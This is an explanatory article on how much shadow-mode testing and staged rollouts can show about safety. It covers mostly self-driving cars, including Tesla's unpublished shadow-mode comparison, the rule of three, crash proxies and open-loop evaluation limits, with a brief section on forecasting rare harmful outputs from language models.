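# Shadow-mode testing and staged rollouts: how much can be learned about safety before anyone is exposed to harm

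## What passive and limited testing are meant to achieve

Developers use passive and limited testing to find out how a new system behaves before many people depend on it. In passive testing, they run the system on real inputs without letting it act. In limited testing, the system acts, but only for a few users, in a small area, or with someone ready to stop it. Makers of self-driving cars rely on both, and companies that build large language models (the software behind chatbots) have adopted close equivalents. How much developers can learn this way depends on what they let the system do and how rarely the failures they worry about occur.

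### The ladder of exposure

A stage's exposure is the number of people the system could harm during that stage, weighted by how severe and how reversible the harm would be. In a staged rollout, the developer raises exposure step by step and decides before each step whether to proceed. The table follows a hypothetical product, software that turns a car left across oncoming traffic, from the lowest exposure to the highest.

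| Step | What the developer does | Who can come to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded data | Feeds last year's camera recordings to the new software and looks at the turns it would have made | Nobody |
| Shadow mode | Runs the software in customers' cars while people drive, and records what it would have done | Nobody, provided the software has no access to the controls |
| Supervised use by a few | Lets the software turn 50 cars, each with a safety monitor (an employee who can stop the car or take over) | The monitors and the people on the road around them |
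| Unsupervised use in a small area or group | Runs 50 driverless taxis inside a geofence, a mapped boundary outside which they may not drive themselves | Passengers and everyone else on those streets |
| General release | Sends the software to every car it has sold | Anyone near any of those cars |

Daniel Pauly, a lawyer writing for the firm Linklaters in 2019, described shadow mode as a system that works in the background and makes hypothetical driving decisions, which the developer compares with the human driver's. Developers hope to find unusual situations that nobody had thought of and to produce evidence of safety. Pauly added that no regulatory or technical standard for shadow modes existed at the time, so each developer could decide for itself what that evidence showed.

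Replay and shadow mode are open-loop tests, in which the system's outputs do not change what happens next. If the software would have turned too early, the recording still shows a human driver waiting and the oncoming car passing safely. In a closed-loop test, on the road or in simulation, the outputs take effect and the system must deal with the consequences. If the software turns too early, it puts the car in front of oncoming traffic and has to get it out of the way. Open-loop results can mislead because they leave out these consequences. Every step from supervised use upward is closed-loop.

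### Three purposes of staging

Developers stage a release to learn about the system, to limit the damage while they learn, and to give other people time to prepare. These people may be regulators writing rules, fire crews learning how to move a stalled driverless car, or programmers repairing flaws that a new AI model could help criminals exploit.

A stage can serve one of these purposes and fail another. Shadow mode prevents almost all damage, but a developer cannot learn from it how other drivers would respond to the software's turns. The developer can learn far more from a supervised trial with thousands of ordinary customers, though this puts some of the risk on pedestrians who never agreed to take part. Keeping a taxi service in a quiet suburb limits the damage, but because the suburb is quiet, the results may not apply to a city centre. This is a selection effect, meaning that the users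 or places in an early stage differ from those in the next in ways that affect safety. Vetted access, in which a developer releases a model only to organisations or people it has approved, can give the developer time to fix problems, but the developer learns little about how the wider public would use the model.

Time to prepare is also of little use if outsiders learn nothing during it. As a partial remedy, *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal et al., 2018) proposed that developers treat "demonstration" as a separate stage between development and commercial service. In this stage, a vehicle goes through a set series of tests, ideally much the same for every company, and people outside the company can see the results. These could serve as a stage gate, meaning the evidence a developer or regulator requires before the next step. RAND, a US research organisation,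 produced the study at the request of Uber's self-driving unit. The study advised regulators and the public to focus on public safety during development and leave the pace of progress to the developer.

### What a clean record proves

Most stage gates come down to some version of "nothing went wrong". Statistics puts a limit on what that can prove.

Suppose that each use of a system carries the same small probability *p* of failure, and that one use does not affect another. The chance of getting through *n* uses without any failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The larger *p* is, the more surprising a clean record becomes. Statisticians conventionally draw the line at a chance of 5%, so the largest *p* that remains compatible with the record is the one for which

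(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three: if *n* independent trials show no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson give the example of a hospital that is short of beds with heart monitors and starts placing low-risk patients in ordinary beds. After six months and 100 patients, nobody has had a cardiac arrest. The rule of three gives a ceiling of 3/100, so the true risk could still be as high as 3% (2.95% if calculated exactly). For a best estimate when no events have occurred, they suggest 2/(5*n*), which is 0.4% here. They prefer this estimate for comparing two treatments, because the ceiling makes almost any new treatment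 look dangerous until a great many patients have had it. The ceiling seems the better guide when deciding whether to expose more people to a serious harm, since the developer needs to know how high the risk could be.

A developer can also use the rule to work out how long to test. Showing that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 uses takes about 3,000 uses without a failure. The rule assumes that *p* stays the same throughout, which is a generous assumption for software that changes every few weeks or a fleet tested on easy streets.

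### How far a car would have to drive

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fully autonomous fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than the US rate in 2013. That year, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover the 275 million miles.

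That assumes a perfect record. Most people would also want to know whether the cars are better than human drivers. If the fleet's true fatality rate were 20% below the human rate, about 5 billion miles would give only an even chance of detecting the difference. An 80% chance would take more than 11 billion miles, or about five centuries for the same hundred cars. For a 5% improvement, the distance rises to 215 billion miles, which Kalra and Paddock call "almost ludicrous".

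People would also die during tests this long. Drivers at the 2013 fatality rate would kill about three people over 275 million miles, and a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would still kill about 99 over 11 billion miles. A trial large enough to prove that improvement would be too large to count as limited testing and would amount to general release.

Early stages are tiny by comparison. Between 2009 and 2015, Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had 11 crashes, two of which caused injuries and none of which were fatal. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a death rate of up to 230 per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate. A fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers would have had a roughly 87% chance of driving that distance without killing anyone. Developers also almost always had trained operators at the wheel during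 these tests, so a clean record is partly due to them.

The rarer and graver the harm, the less a developer can learn about it from a small rollout stage. Small stages are very good at catching common faults, such as an error that occurs once in 1,000 turns, which will almost certainly appear within 5,000 turns. But an error that kills someone once in 50 million miles will probably not appear until the cars are in wide use.

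A decade later, one company has driven roughly the distance Kalra and Paddock had in mind. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, most of them in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. But it drove them while running a taxi service, after the decisions that such a record might have informed. Also, 275 million miles is enough only if there are no deaths. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and strictly, the count should restart after a substantial change to the software.

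Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". They called for simulation, scenario tests, and pilot studies in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share the liability, along with regulation that changes as the pilots produce results. In scenario tests, testers create rare situations instead of waiting for them. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, agree that ordinary driving on public roads covers rare incidents poorly, and that simulators give testers the most control. But they also found a serious weakness in scenario testing. Testers tend to assume that software which passes a hard test would pass an easier one of the same kind, and that software which completes a manoeuvre once would also complete it if started from any point along the way. Most of the eight openly available autopilots they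 tried did not meet these assumptions, so success in a few staged emergencies guarantees less than it seems to.

### Counting lesser events instead

The usual response to the mileage problem is to count events more common than deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet needs only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury to show that it matches the human injury rate, and 1.6 million without a reported crash to show the same for crashes. Hard braking is even more common. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues call driving behaviour that correlates with safety a "leading" measure and actual harm a "lagging" one. Minor crashes are lagging measures, but they can also serve as proxies for deaths.

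In *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, a report for the US road-safety regulator, Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010) set two conditions for a useful proxy: it must have the same or similar causes as crashes, and its frequency must be strongly associated with theirs across different settings. They checked both conditions against a study that had recorded everyday driving in about 100 cars. Near-crashes, in which a driver avoids a crash only by a rapid evasive manoeuvre, happened 10 to 15 times as often as crashes, and each additional near-crash was associated with a 23% higher crash frequency for that driver. The researchers judged near-crashes a useful proxy in small studies, but found that they consistently understated how dangerous a given risk factor was.

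Guo and colleagues also found that drivers reacted in 95% of the near-crashes but only 66% of the crashes. They did not count this against using near-crashes as a proxy for crashes, because they held that a driver's last response does not set the event in motion. Knipling objected in *Naturalistic Driving Events* in 2015 that a missing reaction is often what causes a crash. This objection looks strong for driverless cars, because if the software fails to detect a pedestrian, the car drives on smoothly and the failure does not add to the count of hard braking.

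Minor crashes can also be a misleading proxy for fatal ones, because the two tend to be different types of crash. In Knipling's figures for large US trucks in 2012, head-on collisions with a car that had crossed the centre of the road made up 0.2% of crashes with only property damage but 17.7% of fatal crashes. Crashes with pedestrians or cyclists made up under 0.1% and 9.1%, respectively. A fleet could therefore avoid most minor crashes and be no better at avoiding fatal ones. Knipling does accept narrower proxies, such as hard braking for forward collisions in traffic.

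Recent evidence supports that more modest use. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking recorded by Google's Android Auto with police-reported crashes on individual stretches of road in California and Virginia. In both states, stretches with more hard braking had more crashes, even after adjusting for road type, ramps and lanes. But the coefficient linking the two was more than ten times as large in Virginia as in California. Hard braking can therefore help identify the more dangerous of two roads, but converting it into a number of crashes requires local data. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) likewise concludes that near-miss measures in general are reliable for ranking relative severity but unreliable for estimating absolute risk, which is usually needed at a stage gate.

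For driverless cars already in service, ordinary crashes are the proxy with the most data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, reported in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. It counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. This makes the comparison fairer, because California requires companies testing driverless cars to report property damage of any amount, while IIHS notes that the usual threshold for human drivers is about $1,000.

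It is harder to establish whether fewer crashes also mean fewer deaths. A 2026 report by the group Impact NYC claimed that Waymo had fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire cars but a higher rate of serious or fatal ones. Miller (2026), in the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, calls the claim wrong. It is too early to be very confident about deaths, because at the national rate for human drivers there would have been only about three over Waymo's entire mileage.

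Language models raise the same problem on a larger scale, since a small trial may cover thousands of queries and a released model answers billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a different proxy. They estimated the probability that each query would draw a harmful answer, rather than just recording whether it did. This probability is often tiny but above zero, even for queries that the model nearly always refuses. They then used the ten queries with the highest probabilities to fit a line showing how the worst cases grow with the number of queries, and extended it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse across 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. The method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution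 as users' later queries. Jones and colleagues say that data from a beta test can help with that, but not with changes in use over time.

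## Tesla's shadow mode: what was claimed and what is known

In October 2016, Tesla proposed a way around the mileage problem. It announced that every vehicle it built from then on would have the cameras, sensors and computer for full self-driving, and that the software would run in shadow mode until regulators were satisfied with it. Customers would drive as usual, and each trip would provide more evidence of how the software would have driven.

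### The promise of October 2016

Tesla wanted statistics on the software's false positives and false negatives, according to The Verge's *Tesla’s New Autopilot Will Run in ‘Shadow Mode’* (2016). A false positive is when the software would have acted unnecessarily, for example by braking for a plastic bag, and a false negative is when it would have done nothing although the car needed to brake or steer. After a crash, Tesla could check whether the software would have avoided it. The company could also look for trips that the driver finished safely but on which the software would have crashed.

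Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told reporters that the shadow-mode data would show "a material improvement in the accident rate over manually driven cars", and thought regulators would then be comfortable approving the system. *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars* (Chapman, 2016) reported that Musk planned for Tesla to first collect a statistically significant amount of data showing that the software would avoid crashes and save lives, and only then "allow it to take action".

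This was a claim about driving as a whole. To support it, Tesla would have to estimate how many crashes the software would have had if it had driven all those trips, and compare that with how many its customers actually had.

### What Tesla told California

Companies with a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test self-driving cars on public roads must report each year how far their cars drove autonomously and how often they had to disengage the system. For 2016, Tesla reported just over 500 miles by four prototypes. Electrek's *Tesla reports fully autonomous miles for first time in years* attributes most of that distance to filming demonstration videos.

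Tesla reported no autonomous miles in California for 2017. It explained why in a letter that the trade magazine Automotive Testing Technology International quoted at length. Tesla wrote that no other company in the state's programme had hundreds of thousands of customer-owned cars testing autonomous technology in shadow mode, and that this gave it "billions of miles of real-world driving data". It said it could compare features running in shadow mode with Autopilot, its existing driver-assistance system, and with "how drivers actually drive". Tesla did not give the results of either comparison.

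Tesla also noted in the letter that its customers' cars were not autonomous vehicles under California law, and that nobody had driven them in autonomous mode. This seems a fair reading, since a person did all the driving. But it left outsiders with no report from Tesla on those billions of miles, because nobody can disengage a system that has never been in control. Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, had reported hundreds of thousands of autonomous miles under the same programme. Electrek, whose editor is an avowed fan of Tesla's approach, called Tesla's test programme more opaque than theirs.

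Tesla's report for 2019 covered 12.2 autonomous miles, all from one demonstration run around its Palo Alto headquarters, with no disengagements. In the accompanying letter, Tesla said virtually all its customers consented to having unfinished features run silently in their cars. It described shadow mode as a way to test features before release and collect data to train them, and no longer mentioned a comparison with human drivers.

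### How the cars supply training data

Tesla's engineers have been much more open about training. Most of the detail comes from Andrej Karpathy, who was then Tesla's head of AI.

A car cannot send Tesla everything its cameras record. The data set that Karpathy presented in 2021 held a million ten-second clips and took up 1.5 petabytes, or about 1.5 gigabytes per clip. At that rate, an hour's drive would produce 540 gigabytes. The car therefore has to pick out the moments worth sending, using what Tesla calls a trigger.

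*System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a patent that Tesla first applied for in 2018, explains the procedure with the example of tunnel exits. If the neural network that interprets the camera images often makes mistakes there, engineers collect perhaps a hundred or a thousand examples of tunnel exits and use them to train a small program, the trigger, to recognise more. The trigger takes its input from an intermediate stage of the network already running in the car, so it needs little extra computing power. Tesla can send it to the fleet over the air without changing the software that operates the car, and can begin to receive pictures within minutes.

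In each car, the trigger scores the camera images by how likely they are to show a tunnel exit. If the score is high enough, the car uploads the images, along with data such as its speed, steering and braking. Engineers can add conditions, for example that the images come from certain places, that the driver has just switched off an automated feature, or that each car uploads at most once every 30 minutes. People at Tesla then review and label the images, engineers retrain the network on them, and Tesla sends the improved network to the cars.

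*Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* recounts how Tesla used the method on stop signs partly hidden by leaves. Engineers knew Autopilot had trouble with these signs, partly because the boxes the software drew around them flickered. They trained a detector on the examples they already had and sent it to the fleet with instructions to return similar images. The fleet returned tens of thousands.

After retraining a network, engineers use shadow mode to find where it still goes wrong. They run it silently in customers' cars, collect its errors and use them for the next round of training. This process doesn't require comparing the software with a human driver.

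### Testing a single prediction

Karpathy gave an example in April 2019 at Autonomy Day, a presentation for investors. Tesla wanted its cars to predict cut-ins, in which a car from the next lane moves in front. The training data needed almost no human labelling, because the recordings showed which cars went on to cut in. *Generating ground truth for machine learning from time series elements*, another Tesla patent, explains the method. A computer takes the path that a neighbouring car followed over a series of images and attaches it to an image from the start of the series. The network then learns to predict the path from that early image.

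Tesla could score the new network in much the same way. The network ran silently and predicted cut-ins, and a few seconds later the neighbouring car either moved over or stayed in its lane. Suppose the network predicted 1,000 cut-ins, of which 850 happened, and 950 cut-ins took place in all. The network would have produced 150 false positives and missed 100 cut-ins. Engineers could collect clips of both kinds of error, retrain the network and repeat the test. Tesla switched the detector on about three months before the event, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day* (2019).

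Shadow mode works well here because the silent software does not influence what the neighbouring driver does, so the recording contains the right answer whatever the software predicted. This is slightly less true once Tesla switches the detector on, because a car that slows down for an expected cut-in opens a gap that the other driver may decide to use.

### Seven rounds in 2021

Two years later, Karpathy described a much larger project. Tesla wanted its cars to estimate the distance and speed of other vehicles from cameras alone, without radar. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021) reports that the team spent four months developing more than 200 triggers. Some responded to particular scenes, such as tunnel entrances or cars with objects on the roof. Others responded to inconsistencies, such as those between two cameras or between the cameras and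 the radar.

The newsletter Dynamically Typed describes the cycle that followed. Tesla ran a network silently in customers' cars and observed its predictions. Engineers adjusted the triggers, turned wrong predictions into tests for later versions, added similar examples to the training data and retrained the network. They went through this cycle seven times. The final data set had a million clips containing six billion labelled objects. At 36 frames per second, the rate the chip maker NVIDIA gives, that is about 17 objects per frame, so the same car is presumably counted again in every frame. The labels came from human annotators, radar and neural networks too large to run in a car.

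Tesla looked for errors in how the silent network perceived the road by comparing its output with the older network, the radar and the driver's behaviour. If the network reported a stopped truck ahead and the driver carried on at 65 miles per hour, the network was probably wrong. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but it does not show whether the software would have crashed less often than the driver.

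The resulting data set could not answer that question either. Its million clips last about 2,800 hours. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is roughly 83,000 miles of driving, a tiny fraction of the billions of miles that Tesla cited to California. Tesla chose the clips because they were difficult, which is what engineers need to improve a network. But such clips do not yield a failure rate per mile unless Tesla also knows how many uneventful miles lay between them and how many failures set off no trigger. The inconsistency triggers can catch some problems that nobody foresaw, but they will probably miss an object that every camera and the radar fail to detect, because no inconsistency would arise.

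### Why emergency braking is a good fit

Tesla had described a narrower use of shadow mode a month before Musk's announcement. It wanted its cars to brake for obstacles detected by radar, but radar produces many false alarms. The bottom of a soda can on the road "can appear to be a large and dangerous object", Tesla explained, as quoted by Fortune (2016). When the road dips or climbs, an overhead sign or bridge can also seem to lie directly in the car's path, and by the time the car is close enough to tell, it is too late to brake.

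Tech Insider's *Upgrading Autopilot* reproduces Tesla's proposed solution to false braking. At first the cars would only note the position of signs, bridges and other stationary objects. Each car's computer would then silently compare when it would have braked with what the driver did, and upload the result. If several cars drove safely past the same object, Tesla would add it to a list of harmless objects at known locations. Once the data showed that false braking would be rare, the cars would begin to brake mildly.

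Emergency braking is well suited to shadow-mode testing for two reasons. The system does nothing on almost every mile, so there are few disagreements with the driver and engineers can look into each one. And when the driver passes an object safely without braking, Tesla knows that emergency braking was unnecessary. It does not have to work out how other road users would have responded to a different manoeuvre.

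A large fleet can also measure the false-alarm rate quickly. In July 2016, Tesla said its cars were covering just over 3 million miles a day, according to Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day*. By the rule of three, one day without a false alarm would show with 95% confidence that the software brakes needlessly less than once per million miles. Kalra and Paddock's hundred test cars would need 50 days for the same result.

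It is harder to tell from shadow mode whether the system would brake when it should. Drivers usually brake for an obstacle long before an emergency system would have to, and the log cannot record what the software would have done if they had not. Real crashes are more informative. A car at 30 miles per hour travels about 13 metres each second and needs roughly the same distance to stop when braking hard on a dry road. If a driver hit a parked truck at that speed without braking, and the software would have applied the brakes fully a second and a half before impact, the car would almost certainly have stopped in time. In such a case, Tesla could do what Musk promised and show that the software would have avoided a particular crash.

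Waiting for such data can also leave drivers less protected. The cars that Tesla began selling in October 2016 lacked automatic emergency braking, collision warnings, lane holding and active cruise control, all of which older Teslas had. The Verge reported that Tesla would activate these features once it had "robustly validated" them. The delay protected the new owners from faulty braking but also left them without a safeguard. Shadow mode removes the risk from the software's mistakes but not the risk from the driver's. If a feature prevents more crashes than it causes, every additional month in shadow mode allows some crashes that the feature would have prevented. A developer therefore needs to decide in advance how few false alarms are few enough, which Tesla's public term, "rare", does not specify.

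### The best case for Tesla's method

Shadow mode's greatest attraction is that it can test software over long distances without adding to the danger on the road. At its 2016 pace, Tesla's fleet covered Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in about three months, and the fleet has grown greatly since. The 11 billion miles needed to detect a 20% improvement over human drivers would have taken about ten years at that pace. People would die in crashes over such a distance, but they would be driving those miles anyway, and the software would cause no additional deaths because it does not control the car.

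Tesla's customers also drive almost everywhere, including in snow, on farm roads and through badly marked roadworks, while a company with a few hundred test cars has to choose a few cities. Tesla made this argument to California, writing that it could develop its system more efficiently than by relying on "a limited number of autonomous vehicles tested in limited locations". Shadow mode thus reduces the common selection effect of testing in only a few places. It also covers situations that programmers would not think to put into a simulator, and Karpathy discussed the limits of simulation in the 2019 presentation.

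Even a rough comparison between the software and human drivers can expose serious faults. If the software would have driven through red lights where thousands of customers stopped, Tesla can tell that it is not ready without a sophisticated analysis. Shadow mode can therefore be a cheap and safe way to reject bad versions, and the published accounts give good reason to think that Tesla gets this substantial benefit.

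But Musk claimed more than this. Tesla could use the billions of miles to compare accident rates only if it could tell when the software would have crashed. Crashes are hard to overlook in ordinary testing, but in shadow mode the crashes the software would have caused never happen, so Tesla has to infer them from recordings of drives the software did not control. This is easy for a cut-in prediction or a false braking alarm, but hard for a whole trip, because the test is open-loop, meaning that the software's decisions don't affect the car or the traffic around it.

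In the promised comparison, the crashes that the software would have avoided are therefore easier to count than the crashes it would have caused. Tesla can search its records for the first group because each was a real crash, with a wrecked car and a time of impact. The crashes in the second group never happened, so Tesla would have to look for them among millions of uneventful trips. If it counted the first group well but missed many of the second, the software would look safer than it is.

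### The missing comparison

As of December 2026, Tesla does not appear to have published the comparison with human drivers that Musk promised. There is no such comparison in its letters to California about 2017 and 2019, in the accounts of Karpathy's 2019 and 2021 presentations, or in the patents on collecting and labelling data. The crash figures Tesla publishes for its driving software come from cars with the software engaged and a driver supervising, not from shadow mode.

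For the first few years, Tesla probably had no complete self-driving software to compare with human drivers. At Autonomy Day in April 2019, two and a half years after the original announcement, Musk said that Tesla expected the software to be "feature complete" by the end of that year, implying that it could not yet handle every part of a trip. Tesla could test whether the software recognised stop signs or predicted when other cars would cut in, but an accident rate for software that could not complete a trip would mean very little.

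The software also kept changing. Each of the seven rounds in 2021 produced a new network, so "billions of miles" is a poor guide to how much Tesla knew about any one version. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how many miles each version ran in shadow mode and which features were running.

Outsiders have had little chance to find out how much Tesla uses shadow mode. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019) reports that its writer had asked experts for years and found nobody who knew. At Autonomy Day, Musk indicated that the network was watching and learning even when Autopilot was off, which the article treats as a definitive answer. But the car only collects examples, and Tesla trains a new network elsewhere, so the network in a customer's car does not improve as it drives. Musk's answer is compatible with a complete driving system running silently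 on every trip, and also with a few triggers that detect tunnel exits.

Owners tried to learn more by monitoring the data their cars sent to Tesla. Electrek reported that the company began uploading significant amounts of data from its newer cars in May 2017, and that several owners noticed another large increase towards the end of the year. These observations support Tesla's statement that it was collecting data from customers, but they do not show what the data was for. A car that uploads video for training can produce just as much traffic as one that uploads a log of its hypothetical driving decisions.

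Even without solving the problem of whole trips, Tesla could have published the number of false alarms per million miles for emergency braking, and the share of actual front-end crashes in which the software would have braked in time. A regulator could have checked a sample of both against the recordings. Tesla may well have such figures, and presumably needed something like them to decide when to switch the feature on. Unless Tesla publishes them, nobody outside the company can tell how strict that decision was.

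On Tesla's July 2026 earnings call, its director of autonomous driving software argued that the company's robotaxis were very safe because they had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised in six cities without a major accident, according to Sina Finance's *Tesla Q2 earnings call transcript* (2026). By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a major accident about every 127,000 miles, so it is weak evidence of safety. It is still more direct evidence than the billions of miles in shadow mode, because the software was driving and any crash it caused would have been real.

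## Why disagreement with a human driver does not measure safety

The easiest figure to calculate from shadow-mode data is how often the software would have done something different from the driver. A fall in this figure does not necessarily mean the software is getting safer, because software can match human drivers closely on recordings and still crash soon after it starts controlling the car. Researchers have spent more than a decade working out why this happens and looking for ways to measure safety better from passive data.

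### What a recording leaves out

Once the software chooses a different action from the driver's, the recording no longer shows what would have happened if the software had been driving. *Bridging the Gap between Open Loop Tests and Statistical Validation* (Koenig, Gutbrod and colleagues, 2017) calls this the open-loop problem. *NuPlan* (2021), which introduced a benchmark for driving software, gives the example of overtaking. Whether to carry on or drop back depends on what the surrounding cars do next, and a recording contains only their responses to the human driver. Replayed chatbot conversations have the same problem, because the user's next message responds to the old model's reply.

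Small errors cause the same problem. Software with a slight steering fault might let the car drift 10 cm further to the right every second, which at 65 miles per hour is an error in direction of about a fifth of a degree. In shadow mode, the driver keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so the software always starts from a centred car. Its proposed path is only 10 cm from the driver's after one second, and an hour of driving adds 3,600 of these negligible-looking differences to the log.

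A car 1.9 metres wide in a lane 3.6 metres wide has 85 cm to spare on each side. If the software were steering, the car would cross the line after eight and a half seconds, about 250 metres down the road.

Suppose a steering error in the software would move the car 10 cm sideways each second. If the software also notices that the car is off centre and steers back by half the offset each second, drift and correction balance at 20 cm, and the car stays in its lane. A version without this correction would eventually leave the lane. The two versions would produce almost identical shadow logs, because the human driver keeps the car centred throughout the log.

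The average error also does not show whether the errors cancel out. If each 10 cm error were randomly to the left or right, the car would typically be only about 30 cm off centre after eight and a half seconds, even with no correction. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) explains that random steering errors make a car wobble slightly, while a lasting bias in one direction leads to a crash.

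### How errors compound

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) analyzed how mistakes accumulate in software trained to copy an expert. Suppose the software chooses wrongly with probability *ε* at each step when it is in the kind of situation the expert would be in. If its mistakes had no lasting effect, it would make about *Tε* of them over *T* steps. They proved that the number can instead grow with the square of *T*, up to *T*²*ε*.

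The intuition is that one mistake can take the software into a situation that the expert never got into, and for which it therefore has no example to copy. In the worst case, it gets everything wrong from then on. The chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is about *ε*, as long as *εT* is small. A mistake at the first step spoils all *T* steps, a mistake at the second spoils *T* − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore about

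*ε* × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) ≈ *εT*²/2,

which is within the bound.

Software that makes ten decisions per second and gets one in 10,000 wrong would make an average of 0.06 mistakes in a one-minute drive of 600 decisions, if each mistake were isolated. If it could never recover from a mistake, so every later decision was also wrong, the average would be about 18. Doubling the length of the drive would double the first average and roughly quadruple the second.

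In a follow-up, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), Ross, Gordon and Bagnell showed that the number of mistakes grows only in proportion to *T* if an expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps and *ε* is the error rate in the situations that the software itself gets into. To meet the second condition, they let partly trained software act, asked the expert what to do in the resulting situations, and added the answers to the training data. They tried this on a car-racing video game, among other tasks. However, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can consult the expert as it goes.

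Driving usually goes better than the worst case, in which errors grow with the square of *T*, because a car that is 20 cm off centre can steer back. The more important problem for passive testing is that shadow mode measures how often the software errs in situations created by human drivers, while the software's safety depends on how often it errs in situations it has created itself.

### The driver as a yardstick

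Counting disagreements also assumes the driver was right. If a driver looking at a phone runs a red light and the software would have stopped, the log records a disagreement. Software that copied drivers perfectly would produce no disagreements and would crash as often as they do.

In many other cases, the software and the human driver are both right. One driver may overtake a slow lorry while another stays behind it. Open-loop scores often penalise such valid alternatives, which *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, lists among the structural reasons why they disagree with closed-loop scores. The size of a disagreement is also an unreliable guide to safety. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, note that merging left and merging right can produce exactly the same error, even if one lane is clear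 and the other has a car in it.

Harmless disagreements also vastly outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose a fleet covers a million miles in shadow mode and the software disagrees with the driver once per mile, usually about when to brake or which lane to take. Of these million disagreements, suppose ten would have ended in a crash. Nobody can watch a million clips, so engineers build a filter. It is a very good one, which catches 99% of the dangerous disagreements and wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless ones. The share of flagged clips that are dangerous is then

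(0.99 × 10) / (0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 999,990) ≈ 0.001.

The filter flags about 10,000 clips, and all but ten of them are harmless.

The total number of disagreements is just as misleading as a measure of progress. Suppose the next version would have crashed five times instead of ten, but disagreements rise 20%, to 1.2 million, because it changes lanes earlier than most people do. Judged by that total, the new version would look less safe even though it would have crashed half as often.

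### Simulating forward from a disagreement

Engineers in Germany worked on a repair between about 2015 and 2017. They wanted to keep the long distances that passive testing covers and use simulation to fill in what the recording leaves out. Koenig and colleagues set out the method in four steps:

1. Run the driving function silently in customers' cars, and combine the sensor data into a model of the scene. Because the recording is complete, later measurements can improve earlier ones.
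2. Use what the surrounding drivers went on to do to work out what each of them intended.
3. Start a simulation from the real scene, let the function drive, and simulate how the other drivers would have reacted, given their intentions.
4. Check the simulated drive for errors, report them to the developers, and add up the distance driven safely.

*Validation of vehicles with automated features through the detection of behavioral differences* (2023) describes another way to find moments worth examining. Its framework, Shadow System, captures the human driver's commands and the automated system's separately, so engineers can compare how each would have steered in the same situation. Large differences point to possible problems, but someone still has to establish which of them would have led to harm.

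Whether a decision by the software leads to a crash in simulation depends heavily on what engineers assume about other people. Suppose the software turns left when an oncoming car is 35 metres away and travelling at 30 miles per hour, and the turn takes four seconds. If the oncoming driver never reacts, the cars collide in less than three seconds. A driver who starts braking after one second stops within about 26 metres, but one who takes two seconds needs nearly 40 metres and hits the turning car at roughly 18 miles per hour. That one-second difference determines whether the simulation counts the software's decision as safe, and the recording does not show how quickly the oncoming driver would have reacted.

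Simulators commonly either replay other cars exactly as recorded, so that they do not react to the software's driving, or control them with a simple rule for keeping a safe distance. Both methods distort the result. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes replayed traffic as excessively aggressive and rule-based traffic as unrealistically passive. A developer who uses only passive traffic could overlook dangerous turns because the simulated drivers always make way.

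In *A Counterfactual Safety Margin Perspective on the Scoring of Autonomous Vehicles' Riskiness*, Zanardi, Censi and colleagues (2023) make the assumptions explicit and vary them. They take recordings of an autonomous vehicle's ordinary driving and simulate each scene again with other road users reacting more slowly, looking away for longer, noticing the vehicle later, or ignoring a stop sign. The safety margin is the smallest amount of such misbehaviour that would make a collision likely enough to matter. The margin shrank, as it should, when they deliberately made the driving software worse.

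Insurers and regulators could use this method without access to the company's software. They can calculate a lower limit for the margin by assuming the vehicle would not have reacted at all, and an upper limit by assuming the best possible reaction. To turn margins into a crash rate, however, they would also need to know how often people misbehave to each degree. Zanardi and colleagues suggest estimating this from past insurance claims and from data that autonomous vehicles collect on the road.

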